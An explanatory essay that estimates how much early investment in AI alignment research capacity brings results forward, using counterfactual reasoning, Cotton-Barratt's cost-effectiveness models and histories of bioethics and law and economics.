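# How much early investment in alignment research capacity speeds up the field

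## What a counterfactual speed-up is

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers study how neural networks work internally, test models for deception, devise training methods and develop mathematical theory. Alignment research is part of AI safety, which *When is AI safety research harmful* defines as the attempt to make sure that very powerful AI systems are good for the world.

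A funder can pay for a particular piece of research, or for the people, organisations, training and shared facilities that the field needs to do research. The second group makes up the field's research capacity, and spending meant to enlarge or improve a field is called field-building. Some of this money goes to institutes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists the institutes FAR AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Funders also pay for shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley, California, and for online courses such as BlueDot's. Others give grants directly to researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names two such sources of grants, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security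 Institute.

Capacity building and research overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a call for proposals from a large philanthropic funder, mostly excludes technical research but acknowledges that many grants will include some of both. An institute does both, since its staff write papers and its fellowships train researchers who go on to work elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to one of its members in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

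Advocates of investing in alignment research capacity often promise that it will save time. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute of hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers "to speed up alignment research". The institute's achievements alone would not show how much it sped up the field, because the field would have made some progress without it. In *Evaluating the Performance of Public Research Subsidy Programmes*, the economist Adam Jaffe compares a research programme to a new drug. A patient's recovery is not enough to show that the drug worked, since the patient might have recovered anyway.

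### Two curves

A graph can show how much the field has found out by each date. One curve shows the world in which the funder makes the investment, and another shows the same world without it. The curves are the same until the funder spends the money, and then they separate.

The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier a field reaches a given result because of an investment, compared with the same world without it. It is the horizontal gap between the curves at a fixed level of research. The vertical gap at a fixed date is the extra research that exists on that date because of the investment. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to focus on the horizontal gap in an overview of cost-effectiveness estimates for research, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If people can solve a research problem at all, they will probably solve it eventually, so extra work mainly makes the solution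 arrive sooner.

When the gaps are small, a lead in research can be converted into a lead in time by dividing the extra research by the pace at which the field produces research. A lead of 100 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's work for one year, equals six months for a field of 200 people and about five weeks for a field of 1,000. An investment's speed-up therefore depends on which result one asks about and how fast the field is producing research when it reaches that result.

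Authors use different terms for speeding up work. An evaluation of grants from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova distinguishes "scale additionality", where a project grew because of the grant, from "acceleration additionality", where it moved faster. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws curves for the whole human future and calls a shift to an earlier date an "advancement". He reserves "speed-up" for a lasting change of pace, where people do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A counterfactual speed-up is what Ord calls an advancement.

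Ord also argues that changes of pace often turn out to be advancements. If a change was bound to happen, whoever makes it happen now has only brought it forward. For example, funding the first shared office for alignment researchers might make the field permanently faster, but if somebody else would have opened one anyway two years later, the funder has only given the field an office two years earlier.

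### An invented institute

Suppose for now that the alignment field has a constant 200 researchers. A funder opens an institute with 20 researchers, at $300,000 a year each. It runs for five years, publishes 150 papers and closes, and everyone then goes where they would have been without it. A simple estimate of the speed-up divides the institute's 100 researcher-years by the 200 that the field produces each year, which puts the field six months ahead.

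But suppose that twelve of the 20 left other alignment jobs to come, and that their old employers did not replace them. They would have written most of their papers anyway in their old jobs. This is *displacement*, where funded people or work only replace others that would have existed elsewhere. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, gives the example of a subsidy that encourages businesses to move in from neighbouring places, so that one area's gain is another's loss. The institute then adds eight people to the field instead of 20, which supplies 40 researcher-years and reduces the lead to about ten weeks.

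Funding can also displace other funding. Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, asks whether public funding increases total spending on research or just replaces other sources. If a second philanthropist was about to pay for the same institute, the field ends up larger than it would have been only if that philanthropist's money goes to another alignment group instead of, say, malaria nets. The kind of research probably matters too. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical safety work is less likely than empirical work to get done anyway. If so, an institute of theorists would displace less.

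The institute picked the eight newcomers because they looked likely to succeed, and such people tend to have other ways into the field. This is *selection*, which Jaffe calls the selectivity problem. When a funder backs proposals that it already expects to do well, their later success is weak evidence that the funding had any effect. Suppose five of the eight would have joined the field a year later anyway. The institute then deserves credit for one year of work from each of those five, and for the full five years from each of the other three. That makes 20 researcher-years and a lead of five weeks.

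Real careers seem to come in both kinds. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with a much faster start in a field that Hazell would probably have reached eventually. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, says in the same essay that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." These accounts were hand-picked, and nobody knows much about the career they did not have, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements. The difference between the two cases matters a great deal for the essay's main argument, that a little time spent bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life beats the same time spent on one's own research. If the friend would have joined a year later anyway, the gain is one year of work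 rather than a whole career.

*Crowding in* raises the estimate, whereas the corrections so far have all lowered it. It happens when an investment draws further people or money into the field. Perhaps the institute makes alignment look respectable, and a nearby university hires six people who would otherwise have spent those five years on something else. They add 30 researcher-years, none of which appear in the institute's reports. This brings the total to 50 researcher-years and the lead back up to three months. The charity evaluator GiveWell explains displacement and crowding in with a wedding list. Once one guest has bought the toaster, nobody else will (displacement), but if guests have bought six of twelve place settings, the next guest may well complete the set (crowding in). Crowding in is easy to abuse. If the institute's funder and the university's funder both take credit for the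 same six researchers, their claims add up to twelve people when the university hired only six.

All these calculations assumed that the field stays the same size. Suppose instead that alignment grows to 1,000 researchers, with or without the institute, before it reaches the result that the funder cares about. The institute still adds 50 researcher-years, but a field of that size does as much work in 18 days. This is *catch-up*, in which an early lead fades as the field grows to the size it would have reached anyway. Counting the institute's staff or papers can't measure catch-up, because it depends on what everyone else does later.

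In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a longer-lasting lead than this one, which comes from bringing forward the growth of a movement itself. If the movement gains ten people a day, ten extra members put it a day ahead. It stays a day ahead until it reaches its final size, although the difference in headcount has disappeared by then. How long an institute's lead lasts therefore depends largely on whether it speeds up its field's growth or only adds some work. Cotton-Barratt expects a simple count of new members to overstate the advance, since an intervention rarely moves forward everything that drives growth. An institute might also raise or lower the size at which the field levels off, and then the headcounts with and without it would not converge.

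### From money to risk

A funder of alignment research starts with dollars and usually wants to reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Researcher-years, years of the field's progress, and calendar dates are intermediate units. Estimates come in all of these units, and each conversion between them requires its own assumption.

The hypothetical institute cost $30 million, which is $300,000 for each researcher-year on its payroll but $600,000 for each researcher-year that would not otherwise have happened. The $600,000 figure applies to a larger grant only if there are more suitable people to hire and enough mentors to train them.

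Converting researcher-years into years of progress assumes that one researcher's year is worth about as much as another's and that the years add up. Neither assumption is obviously true. Some estimates use a *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY, which weights a year of labour by the researcher's type and ability and by the topic's relevance, but someone has to choose the weights. Four times as many people may not finish in a quarter of the time, because a result has a *serial depth*, the number of research steps that must be done one after another. Past a certain point, adding people doesn't speed up the work. AI systems that do research make the conversion even harder. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with such systems in research ability. Others in the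 discussion disagreed, partly because newcomers can use the same systems to fill gaps in their skills.

Estimating when a particular result will arrive requires knowing what was holding it up. Even if the institute did three months' worth of the field's work, the result might not arrive three months sooner. It may depend on something that a research budget cannot buy, such as a more capable model to study, or it may come out of a line of work that the institute never touched.

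The last conversion, from dates to risk, depends on the *deadline*, the date by which safety results must exist to affect the AI systems that carry the risk. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-year period, and a result is expected somewhere in the middle of that period, getting the result three months earlier raises its chance of being in time by 2.5 percentage points. The reduction in risk is this increase multiplied by the chance that the result, if it is in time, prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

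The deadline may also move. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that safety work may make AI systems more capable, and so make companies more likely to deploy them. The proposed alignment institute would push the deadline later, since its backers hope to hire capability researchers away from AI companies. Similarly, on Ord's curves, an advancement brings no gain if everything comes earlier, including the end.

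### Where evidence can come from

Nobody can observe the curve the field would have followed without the investment, so it has to be estimated. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), prepared for the public funder UK Research and Innovation, ranks the methods for doing this. It ranks randomised trials highest because the applicants randomly denied support show what would have happened without the programme, but a targeted search found only one such trial of research and innovation funding. Next come comparisons of applicants just above and just below a cut-off score, and studies of cases where an outside accident determined who received support.

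These methods are hard to apply to alignment. In a small, new field, a funder may support nearly everyone who is eligible, which leaves nobody to compare them with. The benefits take years to appear, and a few successes can outweigh many failures, so an average taken early may mislead.

The remaining evidence is indirect and comes in different units. Formal models convert assumptions about a field's growth into a lead in months, but the assumptions have to come from elsewhere. Natural experiments, in which an accident of history lets economists compare similar places with and without a research institution, are probably the best source for estimating the missing curve. But they come from other fields and often measure papers or patents, which gives the upward gap in output rather than the sideways gap in time. Studies of whether other researchers would have done the same work come closer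 to the sideways gap, because they can show how soon a second team reaches a finding.

Histories of fields that funders set out to build cover the decades over which catch-up happens, but historians can't observe what would have happened without the funding, and they may prefer to write about fields that took off. Evaluations of alignment training programmes concern the right field, but they rely heavily on participants' beliefs about what they would otherwise have done, and can estimate little besides researcher-years. The record of alignment research shows only how the field developed with the investments that were made.

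## Models of research that would be done later anyway

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a formula for the expected benefit of spending one more dollar on a research problem, based on the idea that extra work mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. The formula requires guesses about how hard the problem is, how much everyone else spends on it, and what an earlier solution is worth.

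### A problem of unknown difficulty

In the model, every problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total resources people must spend to solve it. Spending less than that produces no partial solution. Nobody knows the total in advance. A publisher can estimate the cost of proofreading a book from the cost of a page, but for fusion power, or for a precise description of human values, even the order of magnitude is a guess. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test for this sort of ignorance, which is that the total should have no more than a 30% chance of falling in any range from X to 10X.

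Someone that ignorant has little reason to think a solution more likely to cost between $1 billion and $2 billion than between $10 billion and $20 billion. The model therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of total resources, which gives every doubling of the total the same chance of success. Let z be the total spent so far, y some larger total, and p the probability that the solution arrives before spending reaches y. The next dollar then has this chance of solving the problem:

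p / (z × ln(y/z))

For example, if a field has spent $1 billion and has a 50% chance of succeeding by the time it has spent $100 billion, it has about a 0.11% chance of succeeding with the next $10 million.

The even spread can hold only over a limited range, and sometimes people know enough to reject it. If part of the task is repetitive work with a known cost, the total can't be lower than that cost. If a slow but certain method exists, probability concentrates at the cost of that method. The main alternative for someone who knows almost nothing is a Pareto distribution, in which larger difficulties are steadily rarer. Like the even spread, it makes the chance of success per dollar proportional to 1/z, so the choice between them changes the estimate by some factor but not its general form.

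### What an extra dollar is worth

In the simplest form of catch-up, suppose the solution would come in year n, when the field is spending R(n) dollars a year. An extra dollar today then brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years.

Let B be the value, in today's money, of having the solution a year sooner. Cotton-Barratt assumes B is the same whenever the solution comes, which is reasonable if the benefit grows with the economy about as fast as people discount the future. If p(n) is the probability that the solution would come in year n, the expected value of the dollar is the sum of p(n) × B / R(n) over all years.

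To simplify the sum, Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a constant rate f, so that R(n) = R(0) × (1+f)^n, where R(0) is spending now. Total spending grows at the same rate and reaches y after N = ln(y/z) / ln(1+f) years. The logarithm of the total rises by an equal amount each year, so each of these N years has the same chance of success, p/N. The expected value becomes

(p/N) × (B/R(0)) × (1 + 1/(1+f) + 1/(1+f)² + …), with N terms in the last bracket.

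When f is small, the bracket adds up to about (1 − z/y)/f. Replacing N with its definition, and using the fact that ln(1+f) is close to f, removes the growth rate altogether. If y is also much larger than z, then 1 − z/y is close to one, and what remains is

expected benefit per dollar = pB / (R(0) × ln(y/z)).

The growth rate cancels because it has two opposite effects. Faster growth makes a solution likely to come sooner, but also makes the extra dollar a smaller share of a year's work when the solution comes.

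*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* presents the formula as a tool for rough calculations, and Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. The estimate starts from $1.5 billion of annual spending, raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. The annual benefit of $1,000 billion, a little over 1% of the world economy, is a guess. The estimate also assumes a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, and ln(100) is 4.6. The benefit per dollar is therefore (0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

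Leaving B out of the formula gives the expected number of years gained per dollar. With the same numbers, an extra $1 billion would bring fusion forward by about eight days on average. This returns $22 billion only because each day of fusion is worth $2.7 billion, so a high benefit per dollar doesn't imply a large speed-up.

GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which correspond to B, 1/R(0) and p/ln(y/z) in the formula. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce this scheme. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to guess, but the logarithm limits the effect of a bad guess. If fusion needed 10,000 times the resources spent so far for an even chance, instead of 100 times, the benefit per dollar would only halve, to $11. The logarithm does not help if a problem is probably impossible, because p is then close to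 zero. The formula also works poorly for problems that nobody could plausibly solve in the next decade or two.

An extra dollar has a second, smaller benefit. When the solution arrives early, a dollar that someone else would have spent finishing the work is free for another use. Discounted at an interest rate i, that dollar is worth 1/(1+i)^n today, times a factor V for how well its owner will spend it. Cotton-Barratt suggests a V of 0.8 for money that would go to useful projects, though not the best ones. Over all years this adds up to roughly pVf / (i × ln(y/z)). With illustrative values of 5% annual growth in spending and a 3% interest rate, the extra dollar for fusion frees about 14 cents. This benefit matters more when a solution is close.

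### One field and three investments

The formula averages over all the dates when a solution might come. The effect of growth on a lead is easier to see with a fixed date. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, grows 25% a year, and would solve its problem in ten years. A funder has $10 million to add.

If the funder spends the money on research now, the field does $10 million more work than it otherwise would. In year ten the field spends $100 million × 1.25^10, or $931 million a year, so the extra work puts it 10/931 of a year ahead, or about four days. If annual spending had stayed at $100 million, the same money would have put the field more than five weeks ahead.

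Suppose instead that the $10 million pays for research capacity that raises all later annual input by 10%. Without it, the field would spend $100 million × (1.25^10 − 1) / ln(1.25), or $3.73 billion, over the ten years. With 10% more input every year, the field reaches that same total when the original schedule would have reached $3.73 billion / 1.1, or $3.39 billion. This happens after 9.62 years, so the solution comes 0.38 years early, or about four and a half months.

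If the lift halves every two years, it falls from 10% at the start to 5% after two years and 0.3% after ten. The extra input adds up to $57 million by year ten. Dividing that by $931 million a year gives 0.062 years, or about three weeks.

The lasting lift has a simple general formula. Let x be the lift, g the field's growth rate, T the date of the solution without the lift and T′ the date with it. The field must do the same total amount of work either way, so

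(1+x) × ((1+g)^T′ − 1) = (1+g)^T − 1.

When the solution is many years away, the two subtracted ones hardly matter. Dropping them leaves (1+g)^(T − T′) = 1+x, and taking logarithms gives the lead:

T − T′ = ln(1+x) / ln(1+g).

This is the time the field would take to grow by x on its own. At 25% growth, a 10% lift saves at most 0.43 years, and the ten-year example falls a little short of that because the lift has not fully built up by then. The limit is one year in a field that grows 10% a year and about seven weeks in one that doubles every year.

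The growth rate, g, depends on what counts as part of the field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, points out that in a new area a narrow count of inputs can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If alignment results depend on machine-learning research generally, counting only people with "alignment" in their job title will give the wrong g.

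The lasting lift gains about 35 times as much time as the one-off spending, and almost all of that difference comes from crowding in. The funder pays $10 million, but the field receives roughly $340 million of extra input before the solution arrives. Either other people supply the rest, or the field's existing money has to buy 10% more research. A funder who claims a gain of months needs a reason to expect one of these, as well as evidence that the lift lasts. Natural experiments on research institutions can provide that evidence.

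### Other funders, partial results and scarce people

Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders do not respond to the extra funding, but guesses that they may give more in the medium term and perhaps withdraw in the long term. If another funder takes $10 million out of the hypothetical field at any point before the problem is solved, the four-day gain disappears.

Cotton-Barratt expected the model's assumptions to cause at most a two- or threefold error in most cases. That seems too optimistic for field-building, since changing one assumption about later input changed the answer 35-fold. People often fund capacity because they hope others will respond.

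The assumption that the solution arrives all at once is also doubtful for alignment. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt agreed that success or failure "is not always a good model". A better test for deception in AI models could be useful years before anyone has a general method for preventing it. An investment then speeds up each result by a different amount. In the invented field, $10 million spent today brings forward a result due in year three by nearly three weeks, and one due in year ten by four days. Treating B as constant is also a problem, because a safety result may be worth little after a deadline.

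Finally, research does not grow in proportion to spending. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* warns that doubling an area's budget would not buy twice as many equally good people. Erdil and colleagues add that heavy spending raises the price of research, and that dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for this, because the next person hired may be less productive than the average. If half of the $10 million goes into higher salaries for people who would have done the same work anyway, the lead is two days.

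### Logarithmic returns to a field

Modelling a whole field, with many problems to solve, requires knowing how progress depends on total resources. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes that progress rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of the total adds about the same amount of progress.

The theory assumes that the difficulty of a field's problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers of problems at each, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones. If researchers take the easiest problems first, the problems at each order of magnitude take ten times as much work as those at the one before and bring the same benefit. Starting with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work produces a similar curve. Even researchers who know nothing about the problems, and work on all of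 them in parallel, get fairly close to this curve. Cotton-Barratt tried this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Extra resources were worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units of work as after 200. With exactly logarithmic returns, they would be worth a fifth as much.

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed this pattern in the 1970s, when he noted that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science multiplied. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) found that in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the number of articles grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold while the breadth of topics they covered grew only by a factor of a few.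 When the number of physics articles fell by four-fifths during the Second World War, the breadth of topics did not shrink.

The largest study is weaker evidence for linear growth than it looks. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 213 million publications and found that knowledge grew linearly while the number of publications grew exponentially. It measured knowledge as the difference between two entropies, or measures of disorder, of the citation network. Such an entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of papers, so the index could not have kept pace with exponential growth whatever scientists had discovered. A separate check on 61 mathematical conjectures found no clear change since 1960 in the time from conjecture to proof, but this is only weak support. The study also found that the pace of growth often changed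 around major breakthroughs, so growth that looks linear over a century can still vary a lot within a decade.

Young fields may not follow the rule. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones, where returns diminish more slowly. The theory also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, and alignment could be one of those. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives a different curve by assuming that the number of opportunities rises steeply as their quality falls. In reply, Cotton-Barratt still preferred the logarithmic model for the difficulty of breakthroughs but thought the alternative might suit opportunities to fund research, since there is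 always plenty of mediocre research to fund.

If progress depends only on the total amount of research done, the choice of curve does not affect how much time an investment gains. A result arrives when the total reaches a certain level, so each of the three investments above gains the same time under logarithmic returns as under square-root returns. The curve does determine how much extra knowledge a lead provides. Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which medical research funding grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade as a result. A one-year lead in that field is worth 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy, whether it comes now or in thirty years.

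### Researchers who duplicate each other

Returns can also diminish because too many people work at the same time, which economists call "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, give the example of two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. The duplication can also be deliberate, as when companies race for a patent.

A standard equation separates this effect from the growing difficulty of new ideas:

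growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the pace by 41%, and if λ is 0.2, by only 15%.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams argue that about 0.5 is a plausible lower bound, and they doubt an earlier estimate of 0.2 partly because it relies on patent counts. Sequeira and Neves combined many estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020) and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias and higher values in studies that measured research by labour. Erdil and colleagues report that setting λ to zero, which would mean that input has no effect,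 often predicts progress at least as well as any available measure of input. This is more likely due to poor measurement than to a real lack of effect. None of these estimates comes from a field as small and new as alignment.

In a field of constant size, a λ of 0.5 roughly halves the lead from a small investment. In a growing field the effect is less obvious, because duplication also slows down the larger field that comes later. The three investments can be recalculated by adding up I^λ, instead of I, until the field reaches the amount it needs:

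| Investment in the invented field | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of research in the first year | 4 days | 5½ days | 4 days |
| Lasting 10% lift in annual input | 0.38 years | 0.28 years | 0.15 years |
| 10% lift that halves every two years | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

Early research loses little of its lead because it is done while the field is small and people get in each other's way less. The lasting lift loses more because much of its extra input arrives when the field is already crowded. Its lead for a distant result still approaches ln(1+x)/ln(1+g), though more slowly, because λ multiplies both logarithms and cancels.

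All of this assumes that more researchers always speed up the work at least a little. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, disputes that in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Some steps have to wait for others to finish, and people can divide and recombine only so much work with the tools they have. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than these constraints have, but that this could change once AI systems do the research. Researchers have barely studied how quickly better tools loosen these constraints.

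Automation could therefore reduce the time that a funder of alignment research gains by investing early, in two ways. If AI systems multiplied the field's useful input tenfold every year, a lasting 10% increase in that input would bring results forward by at most 15 days. If the field instead had more AI researchers than it could use, adding more would not produce results sooner, and only funding that helped them work in parallel would still do so.

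## Histories of fields that funders set out to build

To speed up a field by months rather than days, a funder needs other people to add money or effort, and needs the effect to last. Fields that funders tried to build decades ago are one source of evidence on whether that happens. Muehlhauser (2017) studied eight young fields and movements for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*.

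Open Philanthropy wanted lessons for research on the risks of advanced AI, so Muehlhauser favoured fields that resembled that one as it stood in 2016 and that had good written histories. He found candidates in the funder's earlier work on philanthropy (including a list linked from the post "Philanthropy's Success Stories"), in an almanac of American philanthropy, and by asking colleagues. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but he studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He looked at the other fields more quickly, and aimed to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warns that his impressions of the fields he studied quickly are more likely to be wrong.

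His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. For an academic field, they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort and how much from outside events. This makes it hard to estimate how much the funding sped up a field. If a funder paid for a centre and the field then grew, the centre may have brought that growth forward by twenty years or had no effect.

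### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions and began to call themselves bioethicists.

Two institutes gave early bioethicists somewhere to work. Daniel Callahan took a plan for the first to a neighbour, the psychoanalyst Willard Gaylin, and they founded the Hastings Center in 1969, according to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*. The Rockefeller Foundation, two private donors and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, funded it. The center hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started a journal that soon became the field's leading one. Callahan later wrote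 that they had expected a staff of four or five at most. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote the Belmont Report of 1978, on the ethics of research with human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and that this probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. Judging from the histories, he thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the early philanthropists, though he adds that it is hard to know. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in a history he quotes, think it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Neither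 history estimates how much time the funders gained, which could be three years if the field would only have grown more slowly, but decades if it would have been stillborn.

The growth itself is less clear than it first looks. Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics*, the history that Muehlhauser found most compelling, reports that none of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and that 84% did in 1984. But *Bioethics Education*, another encyclopedia article, attributes an 84% figure to a 1985 study, probably the same one, and describes it as the share of schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. The surveys counted different things:

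| Year | What the survey counted | US medical schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Any teaching of medical ethics | 97 of 107 |
| 1974 | Required exposure to medical ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1985 | Some form of human values curriculum in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | A separate required course | 43 of 127 |
| 2000 | A separate required course | 46 of 125 |
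| 2000 | Ethics as part of a required course | 104 of 125 |

On the strictest count, required courses spread to about a third of schools in 17 years and hardly any further in the next 11. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) notes that the body that accredits American medical schools began to require teaching on ethical subjects in 1985. That was too late to explain much of the 84%, but it may explain why ethics stayed in the curriculum afterwards.

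Baker instead attributes the rise of bioethics to a gap that American medicine had left in medical ethics. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor decide what its ethical principles meant. When courts and officials wanted authoritative answers, organised medicine had none, so they turned to outsiders. Europe had the same new technologies, but its medical societies had kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. American medicine had left a gap in teaching too. No American medical school had required medical ethics, so nobody had published textbooks for it, and when the schools started to require it, their teachers used the Kennedy Institute's textbook.

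A vacancy explains why America had room for a new field, but not who would fill it or when. In Baker's own account, foundations and the government together gave the outsiders their standing. Still, the stronger the demand, the sooner somebody else would have met it, and there are signs that demand was strong. A 1983 survey of larger hospitals found that only 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model bill for setting up such committees, and by 1985, 60% of hospitals had one. The push came from government, although by then bioethicists had become the experts such commissions consulted.

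A 1991 study found that 15 of Canada's 16 medical schools taught and examined medical ethics, and almost all of them used physicians to teach it. In Britain, a 1987 report recommended teaching it, and most schools later did. This suggests that American medical students would have had ethics classes before long even without the Hastings Center, though perhaps taught by doctors and with less about autonomy. The comparison is rough, because American bioethics had spread abroad by then and may have sped up ethics teaching there too.

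A short head start in bioethics may have had a larger effect than its length suggests. Tom Beauchamp, the main author of the Belmont Report, had joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974. If the institute had opened five years later, somebody else would probably have written the report. Muehlhauser thinks that the early laws and court decisions on bioethics still have an outsized effect. The early funders had paid for experts shortly before the government needed some, and he says they "got lucky" in how much their efforts changed.

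### Law and economics

Law and economics applies economic analysis to legal questions that lawyers had not thought of as economic, such as family law. Muehlhauser's history of the field comes from Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged for a foundation to fund a post there. Henry Manne, an academic, drove much of its early growth. He raised money for seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and for a similar programme for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his programmes. Manne also organised a fellowship that helped economics students take law degrees. Of its 33 Olin fellows, 16 won academic posts, mostly in law schools.

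That is an impressive rate, but Muehlhauser gives no figure for similar economists who went without the fellowship. It would have been a good time to enter the field anyway. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". Sometimes a major law review accepted his article only four days after he had the idea. When discoveries are this easy, a funder's money buys many of them. But somebody else would probably have made many of them soon, so the funding may not have brought each one forward by much.

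The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne, and in the early 1980s it began paying for programmes in the field at elite law schools. After Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into law and economics from 1985 to 1989. Teles describes the field as already "becoming part of the mainstream of academic law" by the 1980s, though only a few schools had given it a permanent place. Olin therefore probably sped up the spread of a field that was already growing, and may have made that growth last.

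Donors and academics disagree about how much Olin's funding mattered to law and economics. In *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*, the Philanthropy Roundtable calls it "highly doubtful" that the field would have taken root as it did without Olin, but the Roundtable is an association of donors. In *The Market for Legal Innovation* (2008), Garoupa and Ulen, two law professors who work in the field, reject money as the explanation for why it flourished in the United States and hardly registered in Europe. They credit competition among American law schools for students, professors and grants, which rewards new kinds of scholarship, and an earlier movement called legal realism, which taught American lawyers to study what laws do in practice. They believe that $50 million from Olin would have made no big difference in Europe.

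Most of Garoupa and Ulen's case against money, though, is about whether funders could get a bad idea accepted. They can't think of a discipline that adopted a mistaken view because outsiders paid for it, and they argue that buying a whole profession would require a conspiracy. This doesn't rule out money getting a good idea accepted sooner. They accept that conferences and grants help an idea get a hearing, and that scholars are more likely to adopt an innovation if somebody else covers part of the cost. They also report that a large European grant led the law faculties in Rotterdam and Hamburg to give the field far more attention. Competition may also explain why Olin's money had so much effect, since a centre at Harvard made rival schools want one.

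Dau-Schmidt and Brun also quote the view that economics found "a vacant niche" in American law, and they repeat a comparison of its spread to that of rabbits released in Australia. The legal scholar Depoorter lists several more explanations for the difference between America and Europe, including Europe's politics and the smaller role of judge-made law there, and calls the gap "alleged". If the gap is smaller than Garoupa and Ulen think, Europe is weaker evidence of what America would have been like without Olin.

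Olin spent all its money and closed in 2005, which might have shown how much the field depended on its funding. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that the field had lost both its funding and its momentum. But the article quotes Robert Litan, who also blamed the field's age, saying that it had become very mathematical and hard to understand. The field seems to have run out of easy discoveries and money at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

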